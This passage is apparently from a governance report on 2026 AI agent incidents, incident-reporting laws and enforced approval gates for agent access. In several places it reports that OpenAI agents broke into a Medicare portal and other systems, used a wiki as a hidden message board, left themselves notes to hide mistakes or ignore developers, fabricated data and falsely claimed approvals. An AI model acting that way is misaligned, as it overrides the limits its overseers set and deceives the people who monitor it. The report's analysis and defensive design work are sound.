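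That scope left out the observation in late May and the response on 19 July. It covered the dates of the June alert and the July restart, but the researchers were there to study the models' behaviour, not the staff's decisions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, criticised OpenAI's report for leaving out its employees' reasoning. Without that reasoning, outsiders can't tell whether the responders on 27 June misjudged the danger, lacked authority to stop the test or feared delaying it.

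Official investigators may find out. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general.

### Competing explanations

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that many security experts think ordinary cybersecurity measures could have prevented many incidents of this kind. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of Abundant Security, said OpenAI's security was about what one would expect from a lab that had grown very fast and cared more about beating its rivals than about strengthening its infrastructure (杨, 2026, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the Times article).

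Some critics argue that OpenAI's own rules already required stronger safeguards. The company had classed GPT-5.6 as a high cybersecurity risk, a rating that is supposed to trigger protections against misbehaviour by models in heavy internal use. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked where those safeguards were. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about its risk policy.

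OpenAI puts more weight on the models' growing abilities, writing in July that the main lesson was that security and safety must keep pace with rapidly advancing capabilities. Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that capabilities had grown faster than the company expected, but that there were also internal matters it could improve. The agents exploited previously unknown software flaws, so basic controls might not have contained them. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models got out of test environments and attacked other systems, which makes it harder to attribute everything to one company's management.

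But surprise is a much weaker explanation after 27 June. By then, OpenAI's staff had direct evidence of what the agents were doing, so they did not need to predict anything to stop the test.

Nguyen and colleagues hold management responsible and argue that calling the agents "rogue" draws attention away from the decisions that shaped the test. They also argue that investigators who focus on the models' behaviour risk making the company's defence for it. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned in the autumn and called the company's culture broken. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that looking for problems and then improving the guardrails "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

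Weak controls and capable models explain fairly well how the agents got out, but not why the tests continued after OpenAI's staff had seen the behaviour twice. The evidence points to organisational failures: there was no clear threshold, nobody connected the cases and, if the employees' account is right, staff were under pressure to finish on time. Stopping the test on 27 June might only have delayed a breach, since the models would have kept the same tendencies, but it would have given OpenAI time to connect the cases.

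It is also uncertain whether staff will speak up next time. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in early October. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation. They told NPR that the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety or working with outside researchers (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. Under disclosure rules that OpenAI introduced in September, employees can flag suspected cases and appeal to senior leaders if overruled, but they may hesitate if they believe their former colleagues' account.

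## When must an incident be reported outside the organisation?

Some laws, and some codes that organisations sign, require an organisation to report certain incidents to an authority within a set number of hours or days, usually counted from when it learns of the incident. The people who first notice an incident seldom know these rules, so the organisation has to turn each deadline into an escalation threshold that they can apply.

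### Turning a deadline into a threshold

Suppose the retailer's support agent sends a real customer's record to a stranger. UK data-protection law gives the retailer 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Regulators generally treat an organisation as aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has happened, which allows time for a short investigation. But a support supervisor who reads the agent's reply at 5 pm on Friday needs no investigation to be certain. If the supervisor doesn't tell the security team until 9 am on Monday, 64 of the 72 hours may already have gone.

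The internal threshold therefore has to be looser than the legal definition. If responders wait until they are sure that a case is reportable, they use up the time that the lawyers need. They should pass on any case that might qualify, on the basis of questions they can answer without legal training:

- Has anyone outside the organisation been harmed, or might they be soon?
- Has an agent entered a system that belongs to someone else?
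- Has a model hidden its actions from the people or software monitoring it?

A case with a "yes" or "don't know" answer should go to a named lawyer, along with the time of the first alert. With a five-day deadline, the organisation might allow one day for the case to reach the lawyer, two to establish the main facts and one for drafting and approval, leaving one day spare. The lawyer needs a deputy because weekends count towards the deadline.

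### Four sets of rules

The table covers four sets of rules written specifically for AI, as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | Event covered | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National market surveillance authority | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Postponement agreed, to December 2027 or August 2028 |
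| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | EU AI Office and national authorities | 5 days from awareness for a cybersecurity breach; otherwise 2, 10 or 15, as above | Applied since August 2025 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Critical safety incidents (defined below) | Developers of frontier models | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
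| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | Large frontier developers | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Starts January 2027 |

Whether Article 73 applies depends on what a system is for. The CV screener would count as high-risk because the Act puts recruitment in that class, but the retailer's support agent probably wouldn't. A candidate who uses a hidden line of text to get an interview has not caused a serious incident. If the screener illegally rejected women, however, its provider might have to report a breach of fundamental rights, and an employer that discovered this would have to tell the provider immediately. The duty was meant to start in August 2026, but in May EU negotiators agreed to postpone the high-risk rules until December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products,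 so Article 73 has little practical effect yet.

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The voluntary code of practice gives them a recognised way to meet this duty and sets deadlines in days. OpenAI has signed the whole code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Reports under the code go to authorities, not the public.

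California's law, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a critical safety incident as one of four things:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law reserves "catastrophic" for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
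3. A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

Only the fourth can apply before anyone has been hurt. The report is short and covers the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer can add to it later, so an incomplete investigation doesn't justify missing the deadline.

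The date a reporting deadline runs from matters as much as its length. An analysis by the California State Assembly described the deadline as 15 days from the incident, but the enacted law counts from discovery. Counting from the incident would have made the deadline impossible to meet if nobody noticed the incident for two months, but counting from discovery gives a developer no legal reason to look harder, since it never has to report an incident it doesn't discover.

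Outsiders will learn little from these reports. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot obtain them through records requests, and that the versions shared with legislators and the governor may omit what companies call trade secrets. From 2027 the emergency office must publish a yearly report. The text of the law, as reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, limits that report to anonymised and aggregated information. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what consequences a company's report will have.

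New York's RAISE Act has the shortest general deadline of the four. In the version that legislators passed in June 2025, the 72 hours started when a developer knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. It also covered a model that acted without a user's request, if the behaviour was demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the act much closer to California's. Developers therefore avoid two conflicting definitions, but the act lost the category for models acting without a user's request, which would have fitted the events of 2026 well.

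### The German wiki

In early September 2026, researchers and journalists revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and used it as a message board. The Next Web reported roughly 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after others had reported it. Reuters found that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. A spokesperson said the company's lawyers had not discouraged an investigation.

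OpenAI had classified the two cases differently. It handled Hugging Face as a security incident and disclosed its role the day after finding the evidence. The wiki looked like another example of misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI saw it as similar to behaviour already described in its research on coding agents. Research findings have no disclosure deadline, so the classification largely determined how long the public waited to hear about each case.

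The wiki fits none of the four sets of rules well. It caused no known injury or serious damage, and filling an abandoned website with notes is hard to describe as a serious cybersecurity breach. California's fourth category comes closest, if the agents used the wiki to get around their developer's controls. But someone would have to prove deception and materially increased catastrophic risk, and a lawyer could reasonably advise that 18,000 posts on an abandoned site were evidence of neither.

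OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web objected that OpenAI had signed a code with reporting deadlines, but accepted that the code has the same gap. Both points are fair. The wiki did very little harm, but it was valuable as a warning because agents had also set up message boards before the attack on Hugging Face. Reporting rules based on harm almost inevitably leave out such warnings.

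### The Medicare portal

The second case did involve a break-in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then turned to a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. There it found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read program files and settings, retrieved public and non-public data, and created a small test file.

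OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or other personal information. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, who called the information "not particularly sensitive". The delay became as much of a scandal as the breach. (Prime Minister Anthony Albanese first dated the breach to 18 July; the tabled documents and later reports place it in June.)

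| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| From the prime minister's office to the public | 19 to 24 September | 5 |

A reporting deadline could have shortened only the second stage. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 15 August, a five-day one on 17 August and a 15-day one on 27 August, all well before the email. The first and longest stage was a failure of monitoring. A law can shorten that stage only by requiring developers to monitor their agents, which is a separate duty from reporting incidents.

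Probably none of the deadlines applied. Nobody was hurt, which rules out most of California's definition. The EU code fits better, since an agent taking over part of a government server is arguably a serious cybersecurity breach. Even then, OpenAI would have reported to the AI Office rather than to the server's owner. None of the four sets of rules requires a developer to tell the owner of a computer that its model broke into it, although the owner is the one who can fix the vulnerability.

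In the third stage, Australia was itself slow to escalate the report. OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 am in an inbox for tips from the public. Services Australia's security team found it almost 36 hours later in a daily sweep, began to check the claim after the weekend, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. Several national bodies that might have helped, including the AI Safety Institute, did not hear for nine days. The government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave a technical briefing on 22 September.

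Albanese criticised both the delay and the way OpenAI had delivered the news. A company that has broken into a government system should phone the agency's security chief and get confirmation that somebody is dealing with the breach. The agency, whose security operations centre already worked around the clock, could have set a threshold for its tip inbox so that any message from a company admitting to unauthorised access reached a person on duty within an hour.

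In November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the third, which asks the government to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting that covers "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". The headline of The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) overstates this, because the government has agreed only to consider mandatory reporting. The government has also announced an AI safety regulator, and legislation may follow in 2027. If the final law keeps the reference to misaligned behaviour, it could cover the German wiki as well as the Medicare portal. It would then need a minimum severity threshold, or developers would have to report every coding agent that exaggerates its success.

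### OpenAI's voluntary process

OpenAI promised a disclosure framework in response to the wiki incident. It published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, six days after its email to Services Australia. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI conceded its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

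Fried and Sabin describe how a case moves through the process. Any employee may flag a suspected example of misalignment. The safety and alignment teams review it and put it on one of three tracks:

| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases that involve third parties | Longer, with no fixed number of days |

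OpenAI may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, but security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details. The company says it will lean towards publishing when it is unsure how significant a case is.

An employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose a case but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership. This helps when a middle manager has blocked a report to avoid embarrassment, but it would have helped less with the wiki if Reuters is right that the leaders had kept it quiet. An appeal to the board's safety committee would be more independent. California law protects certain employees who go to the attorney general or a federal authority, but they need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Few of the cases so far would clearly meet the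 danger condition.

The first six reports came out with the framework. During the training of an unreleased model, OpenAI found 27 summaries in which the model had left itself instructions, including to ignore messages from its developer. In training runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, models left themselves notes about hiding mistakes. Another model searched public code for exposed access keys and, when it still couldn't find the earnings data it was looking for, made the data up. The remaining reports covered files that models uploaded to public websites and messages they exchanged through an internal software repository.

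The notes about hiding mistakes are probably the closest of the six to California's fourth category, since one instruction told the model to be transparent only if asked. The developer is the first to judge whether they demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's framework helps here because staff can flag such a case without settling the legal question.

### The October disclosures

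A month later, OpenAI disclosed four more cases, all from June. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that the company had discovered three of them only in August or September. OpenAI rated two of the four as critical. In one, a model got around access controls that had blocked it and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website. In the other, a model that was looking up public data accessed and changed live internal systems. A third case involved a payment on 26 June from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given the model. OpenAI found the payment in September.

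Twelve business days from the framework's launch ended on 2 October, and any of these cases that OpenAI already knew about at launch became public at least a week after that date. OpenAI may not have missed a target, because cases involving other people's systems belong on the track without one. The fixed targets therefore cover mainly the simpler cases, while disclosure of a critical break-in can be delayed indefinitely. A maximum period for the slowest track, even a generous one such as 60 days, would at least require someone to explain an overrun.

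The process looks better when OpenAI notices a problem quickly. The most recent of the 19 cases on its disclosure page occurred on 6 October, when a model OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports. The case was public by 16 October, within eight business days. Most of the older cases date from May and June, before OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation runs. If the extended monitoring works, the gap between an event and its discovery should shrink in later disclosures. Outsiders can check this as long as OpenAI keeps publishing both dates.

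The process is also voluntary, so OpenAI can leave a case unpublished or change the targets. Nobody outside the company can count the cases it decided not to disclose. Kai Chen told Fried and Sabin that OpenAI hoped the framework would inform future rules. The October cases suggest that such rules should require developers to record the date each case happened, the date they found it and the date they told the people affected.

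### Early disclosure or delay?

Early notice lets other people protect themselves. Between 12 August and 10 September, OpenAI knew of a flaw in a government server but the agency that ran it did not. Someone else could have found the same flaw in those 29 days. Evidence can also be lost during a delay, because many organisations delete detailed logs after a few weeks or months. An agency that hears in September about a break-in in June may no longer be able to check the intruder's account of it. Other AI developers benefit from early notice too, since a company that had read about agents using a wiki as a message board could have looked for the same behaviour in its own tests.

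The case for delay is strongest when a flaw has not been fixed, because a public report that explains how an agent got into a server also shows other attackers how to do it. Security researchers therefore usually tell the software's maker privately and give it time, often about 90 days, to fix the flaw before they publish. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets rules of this kind for flaws OpenAI finds in other companies' software. Early accounts may also be wrong, and a developer that publishes every suspicion could alarm people about attacks that never happened.

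These are reasons to delay a public announcement, but not to keep the news from the owner of the affected system, who cannot fix a flaw without knowing about it. In August, OpenAI could have sent Services Australia a warning marked as unconfirmed and withheld the technical details from the public until the agency had closed the portal. OpenAI may have wanted to verify the case first, which is understandable in a review of billions of runs, but the agency's server logs would probably have made verification faster.

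Once the owner knows, the two sides can agree on a date for publication. The tabled messages show that Australian officials worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. A government may have good reasons to want more time, such as moving data to a safer system, but it may also want to avoid embarrassment. A deadline protects the public from delay by either side, provided they set it when the owner is first warned, before either knows how bad the story will look.

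## How can approval be made a technical precondition for access?

Reporting rules apply after something has gone wrong, while an approval gate controls beforehand what an AI system can reach. Many organisations have such a gate only as a written policy. Suppose the retailer's policy says that Helen Marsh must approve any AI agent's access to customer records. A database administrator in a hurry can still create the account without her approval, and the retailer may not notice until the next audit. An enforced gate prevents this because the software that issues credentials first checks for a valid approval.

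The retailer still needs the written policy, since somebody has to decide who may approve what. The software only ensures that nobody skips the approval step, and it can't verify that the approver thought about the decision.

### From request to removal

For the support agent, an enforced gate might work like this:

1. Request. The agent's engineer asks for a specific permission, such as reading one customer's orders, and states the purpose, the system version and how long the agent needs it.
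2. Risk tier. Software assigns a tier according to the data and actions involved. Reading public delivery prices might need no human approval, while reading one customer's record needs Helen Marsh's and reading every record also needs the security chief's.
3. Register lookup. Software finds the open risk-register entries for the agent, its model and the data, and shows them to the approver.
4. Decision. The named authority approves, narrows or refuses the request.
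5. Approval record. The authority digitally signs a record of the agent, system version, permissions, conditions and expiry date. If anyone changes these details later, the signature no longer matches.
6. Policy check. The identity system, which issues accounts and credentials, compares the request with the approval record and the register.
7. Credential. If every check passes, the identity system creates a credential with only the approved permissions, valid for an hour.
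8. Logging. The system records each decision, including refusals.
9. Review. Helen Marsh periodically confirms that the agent still needs the permission.
10. Removal. The identity system stops renewing the credential when the approval expires, the owner withdraws it or a new register entry blocks it.

An agent can easily write "approved" in a ticket, and some of the coding agents in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* falsely claimed a reviewer's approval. The gate should therefore accept only approvals signed with a key that the agent can't use.

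Goli (2026) argues in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI* that a policy layer, not the model's own reasoning, should make and record authorisation decisions. The record should show the decision, the policy version, the relevant inputs and any human approval. The policy version lets an investigator tell whether the gate malfunctioned or correctly applied a bad rule.

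### The rule in pseudocode

The identity system could apply this rule at step 6:

```
decide(request):
    result = DENY
    try:
        a = approval record for this request
        if  a exists and its signature is valid
        and a.approver has authority for risk_tier(request)
        and a.approver is not request.requester
        and request.system_version == a.system_version
        and request.permissions are all within a.scope
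        and now < a.expiry
        and no open register entry blocks these permissions
        then result = ALLOW until min(a.expiry, now + 1 hour)
    on error:
        result = DENY
    log(request, result, reason)
    return result
```

The software denies access by default and grants it only if every condition holds. A missing record, an expired approval or a broken connection to the register therefore blocks access. If the software instead allowed access unless it found a reason to refuse, the agent would get in whenever the register was offline. For tiers that need two approvals, the software would run the signature and authority checks on both.

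The identity system reruns the rule each time the credential needs renewing. If the red team opens a new entry at noon, the agent loses the affected permission by one o'clock, even if no administrator has read the entry.

The version check can catch only the changes the retailer knows about. The retailer knows when it changes its own instructions or tools, but a supplier might update the model under the same name. The contract should therefore require the supplier to give notice of updates.

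### The support agent at the gate

The interim staff checks after the October test left the agent able to read the whole database. With an enforced gate, register entry SUP-014 can block the agent's database access until someone has repaired the flaw and the red team has retested it. Until then, the agent can read and sort emails, and staff look up orders.

| Date in 2026 | Permission requested | Result | Reason |
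|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Read the email it is answering | Allow | SUP-014 doesn't block it. |
| 8 October | Read all customer records | Deny | SUP-014 blocks it. |
| 30 October | Read the verified sender's own record | Deny | The repair is in place, but the register has no retest result. |
| 2 November | Read the verified sender's own record | Allow | The retest succeeded and Helen Marsh has approved. |
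| 2 November | Read all customer records | Deny | No approval covers it. |

The email permission covers only the message the agent is answering. If the agent could search the whole support inbox, an attacker might get another customer's address from an old email without accessing the database.

The entry also needs a field that lists what it blocks and what would lift the block. The retailer plans to keep SUP-014 open for several months after the repair to collect evidence, and a gate that denied access whenever an entry was open would shut the agent out throughout. With the extra field, the gate can lift the block on the narrow permission based on the red team's retest result, while the entry stays open.

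For the retest, the red team has to try the agent's new database permission before the gate grants it. The retailer can make this possible with a copy of the database that contains invented customers, and a credential that works only on that copy and expires after a day.

### Account approval and system authorisation

Both halves of this gate have precedents in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue from which US federal agencies choose safeguards. According to Open Security Architecture's *AC-02 Account Management*, control AC-2 requires an organisation to name the people or roles who approve requests to create accounts, and to specify each account's privileges. The control applies to low-, moderate- and high-impact systems.

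An organisation could meet that requirement with paper forms. For moderate- and high-impact systems, NIST adds automated mechanisms for creating, changing, disabling and removing accounts. But STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* shows that these mechanisms can include email and telephone notifications, which wouldn't stop an administrator from creating an unapproved account. A separate control, AC-3, requires systems to enforce approved permissions. The retailer's gate connects approval to enforcement by making the approval an input to the software that enforces it.

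Control CA-6 applies to whole systems instead of accounts. CSF Tools' *CA-6* requires a senior official to authorise a system before it begins operating. Open Security Architecture quotes NIST's guidance that this is a management decision in which the official explicitly accepts the risk. The organisation chooses how often to update the authorisation. For an AI agent, the retest trigger in the risk register should also reopen the authorisation.

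### Agent identity

An identity system can apply these controls only if it can identify the agent requesting access. If the support agent logs in with Helen Marsh's password, it can read everything she can, and the log will record its actions as hers. In NIST's post *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo describe such credential sharing as a common way to give agents access. They recommend giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it.

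They also warn about long-lived keys, which work for anyone who obtains a copy and which developers often leave in configuration files and logs. Broad permissions are a particular problem with agents, because an agent may try many routes to its goal and use data or tools nobody expected. Even an agent with narrow permissions may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access, so the retailer has to clear out old keys elsewhere in its systems as well as secure the agent's account.

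Fisher and Galluzzo were drawing on responses to a NIST draft from February 2026. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project to show how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. Several of their candidate standards correspond to steps in the retailer's gate:

| Standard | Function | Use in the gate |
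|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Gives running software a cryptographic identity | Identifies the agent that is asking |
| NGAC | Applies detailed access rules, which events can update | Checks permissions and reacts to new register entries |
| OAuth | Issues tokens that carry limited permissions | Creates the short-lived credential |
| SCIM | Creates, updates and removes identities across systems | Removes the agent's accounts when it is retired |

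None of these standards determines whether a finding is serious enough to block access, so the retailer would have to build its own link to its risk register.

Booth and colleagues also list open questions. One is how to give an agent only the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. This is easier for the support agent, which answers customers' emails, than for a research agent with an open-ended task. Another question is what to do when an agent combines pieces of information that are harmless separately but sensitive together. A permission check on each record would miss this, because each request would be legitimate.

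The work is still at an early stage. Comments closed on 2 April, and *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. By November, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, had published a summary of them but no finished guide, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for superintelligence. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, by Giella (2026), reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to use the term in place of AI.) The first project will cover agents inside an enterprise but not external agents from untrusted sources, so a retailer whose customers send their own shopping agents to its website will have to wait longer for guidance.

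### The US rule on high-impact AI

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) requires US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI systems and assess their risks before using them. Vought set these conditions as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' management. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, among other things, people's rights or safety.

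Before deployment, an agency must test the system in a way that reflects expected real-world results. If it can't inspect the model, it can send queries to the service and examine the answers. The agency must also complete an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, likely effects on the public and schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who took no part in development reviews the assessment. The official who accepts the risk receives any comments from the reviewer and then signs.

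Agencies had until April 2026 to document their compliance. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI. Vought's memorandum doesn't require software to enforce this, so the gate is a policy that an agency may or may not enforce technically. An agency can have the signature without authorisation for the wider information system, or the authorisation without the signature.

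Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them and the agency tracks them centrally. People affected should be able to opt in and out where possible, and the agency should still follow the minimum practices where practicable. The rule excludes national security systems, and intelligence agencies don't have to follow the high-impact practices.

The chief AI officer can also waive one or more requirements for a specific system. The procedure has several parts:

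- The officer consults other relevant officials and assesses the risks of that system in its context.
- The officer states in writing that meeting the requirement would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations.
- The agency reports the waiver and its evidence to OMB within 30 days and, where law and policy allow, publishes a summary.
- The officer confirms each year that the waiver is still valid, reassesses it if conditions change significantly, and may revoke it at any time.

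The officer can't delegate the power to grant waivers. This prevents project managers with deadlines from granting them, but the officer is also responsible for promoting AI adoption across the agency. Reporting waivers to OMB provides some outside scrutiny, but only after the officer has granted them.

Homeland Security's own directive, which took effect in September 2026, gives its chief AI officer broader discretion. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reported that the officer can waive any requirement in the directive, including its bans on certain uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the waiver needs no independent review, notice to Congress or the public, or expiry date. Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the OMB procedure should still apply to high-impact systems, but the department's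 additional bans have less protection.

An agency can also avoid the gate by classifying a system as something other than high-impact. Vought's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes pre-employment screening for federal jobs, so the CV screener would normally qualify. But an official may document that a particular use doesn't meet the definition. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, said AI that supports applicant evaluation probably falls outside the category. That position is defensible if a person makes the real decision. But if recruiters read only the highest-scoring CVs, a hidden instruction in a CV could still determine who gets an interview. An enforced gate should therefore require someone other than the requester to confirm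 a low-risk classification.

### The Security Autonomy Matrix

Once an agent has a permission, the retailer still has to decide whether the agent may use it on its own. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, August 2026) offers a table for recording such decisions. The table is meant for AI agents that do security work, but Zeltser suggests that other departments can use the same columns. He cites a survey by the training organisation SANS in which 41% of organisations said they used generative AI for security tasks under strict policy, while 39% said their use was informal, with no policy.

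The matrix has one row for each workflow in which an AI's mistakes would be costly or hard to reverse. Zeltser's summary for SANS divides agents' actions into five classes (read, write, send, spend and delete) and gives each class its own level of autonomy. Applied to the support agent's replies, the levels would look like this:

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | A person does all the work. | Staff write every reply. |
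| Advisory | The AI recommends and a person acts. | The agent drafts a reply, and staff send it. |
| Supervised | The AI acts after a person approves. | The agent sends a reply once staff approve it. |
| Conditional | The AI acts within set limits, and a person handles exceptions. | The agent answers delivery questions and passes complaints to staff. |
| Independent | The AI acts alone, and a person audits it later. | Staff check a sample of replies each week. |

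Zeltser considers the step from supervised to conditional the largest, because the agent no longer needs approval for each action. The right level depends on how much damage a mistake would do and how fast someone could reverse it. Changing the action can therefore be as useful as changing the level. An agent that moves suspected phishing emails to a recoverable quarantine needs less supervision than one that permanently deletes them. Staff can't unsend a reply to a customer, but the retailer could hold each one for ten minutes so they have time to cancel it.

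A complete row records five decisions. The support agent's might look like this after the November retest:

| Decision | Entry for the support agent |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Reading the current email: independent. Reading the sender's record: conditional. Sending customer data: supervised. |
| Accountable person | Helen Marsh |
| Gate | A member of staff approves each reply that contains customer data. |
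| Residual risk | An attacker who has taken over a customer's email account could obtain that customer's record. The agent never sends full addresses. |
| Reevaluation trigger | Any change to the model, instructions, tools or permissions, or one wrongful disclosure. The row expires on 31 January 2027. |

The expiry date is 90 days after the retest, which matches the interval in the register. Zeltser wants agents to earn more autonomy through a good record and lose it when they make mistakes. A new model version reopens the decision, because the agent earned its autonomy under the old version.

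"Gate" has a looser meaning in the matrix than in the retailer's access process. It includes a point where a person can override or roll back an action the AI has already taken. A gate after the action is acceptable when the AI quarantines an email but useless once it has disclosed an address. Zeltser also treats the matrix as a policy that needs enforcement, through permission settings where possible and manual checks elsewhere. The retailer could store each row in a form the identity system can read, so that the permission expires with the row. It should also link the row to SUP-014, because the matrix has no column for open findings.

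### Separating the requester from the approver

The rule in the pseudocode rejects an approval from the person who made the request. Amazon's peer-review rule for access to live systems follows the same principle. Comparing two names gives little protection, though, because a manager can approve a request that they asked a junior colleague to file, or one person may have two accounts. The retailer can reduce this problem by having the red team sign the retest result. Helen Marsh would then need evidence from people who don't report to her and who gain nothing from getting the agent back into service.

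Fisher and Galluzzo warn that an AI agent running on someone's computer under that person's account can impersonate them. If Helen Marsh used such an agent, it might be able to open the approval page and approve a request in her name. The requester and approver would have different names, so the record would look valid. Approvals for higher tiers should therefore require something the agent can't do, such as touching a physical security key.

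Frequent requests also weaken approval. Attackers sometimes send someone so many login prompts that the person eventually accepts one, and NIST expects people to approve requests just as reflexively when agents constantly ask for permission. One remedy is to approve a plan in advance. Helen Marsh could approve reading the sender's own record for 90 days, and the identity system could then apply that limit to every email without asking her again.

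### Expiry and revocation

Short-lived credentials limit the damage from a mistaken approval or a stolen key. If a register entry opens at a random moment, a credential renewed every hour lasts another 30 minutes on average and 60 at most, while a 90-day key lasts another 45 days on average. But if the identity system fails, an agent with hourly renewal can't renew its credential, so it loses access within the hour and staff have to take over.

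Half an hour is too long during a serious incident, so the retailer also needs revocation, which cancels a credential before it expires. Many systems accept any unexpired token with a valid signature, without checking with the issuer whether it has been revoked. To enforce revocation, the database would have to check a list of revoked tokens or query the identity system for each request, which adds a short delay. NIST also points to a protocol that ties a token to a private key, so that a thief who has copied only the token can't use it.

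Revoking the credential may not stop work already in progress. Goli recommends a tested procedure that stops the agent, revokes its credentials and cancels its queued actions. At the retailer, a reply containing another customer's address could be waiting in the outgoing queue when responders revoke database access. The mail system would still send it, because the agent has already read the record.

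### Emergency access

A gate that denies by default will sometimes refuse access that people urgently need. For example, the register may be offline while responders are trying to find out whose records an agent has disclosed. Organisations usually prepare for this with an emergency procedure, often called "break-glass" access. The account controls in NIST's catalogue include automated management of temporary and emergency accounts.

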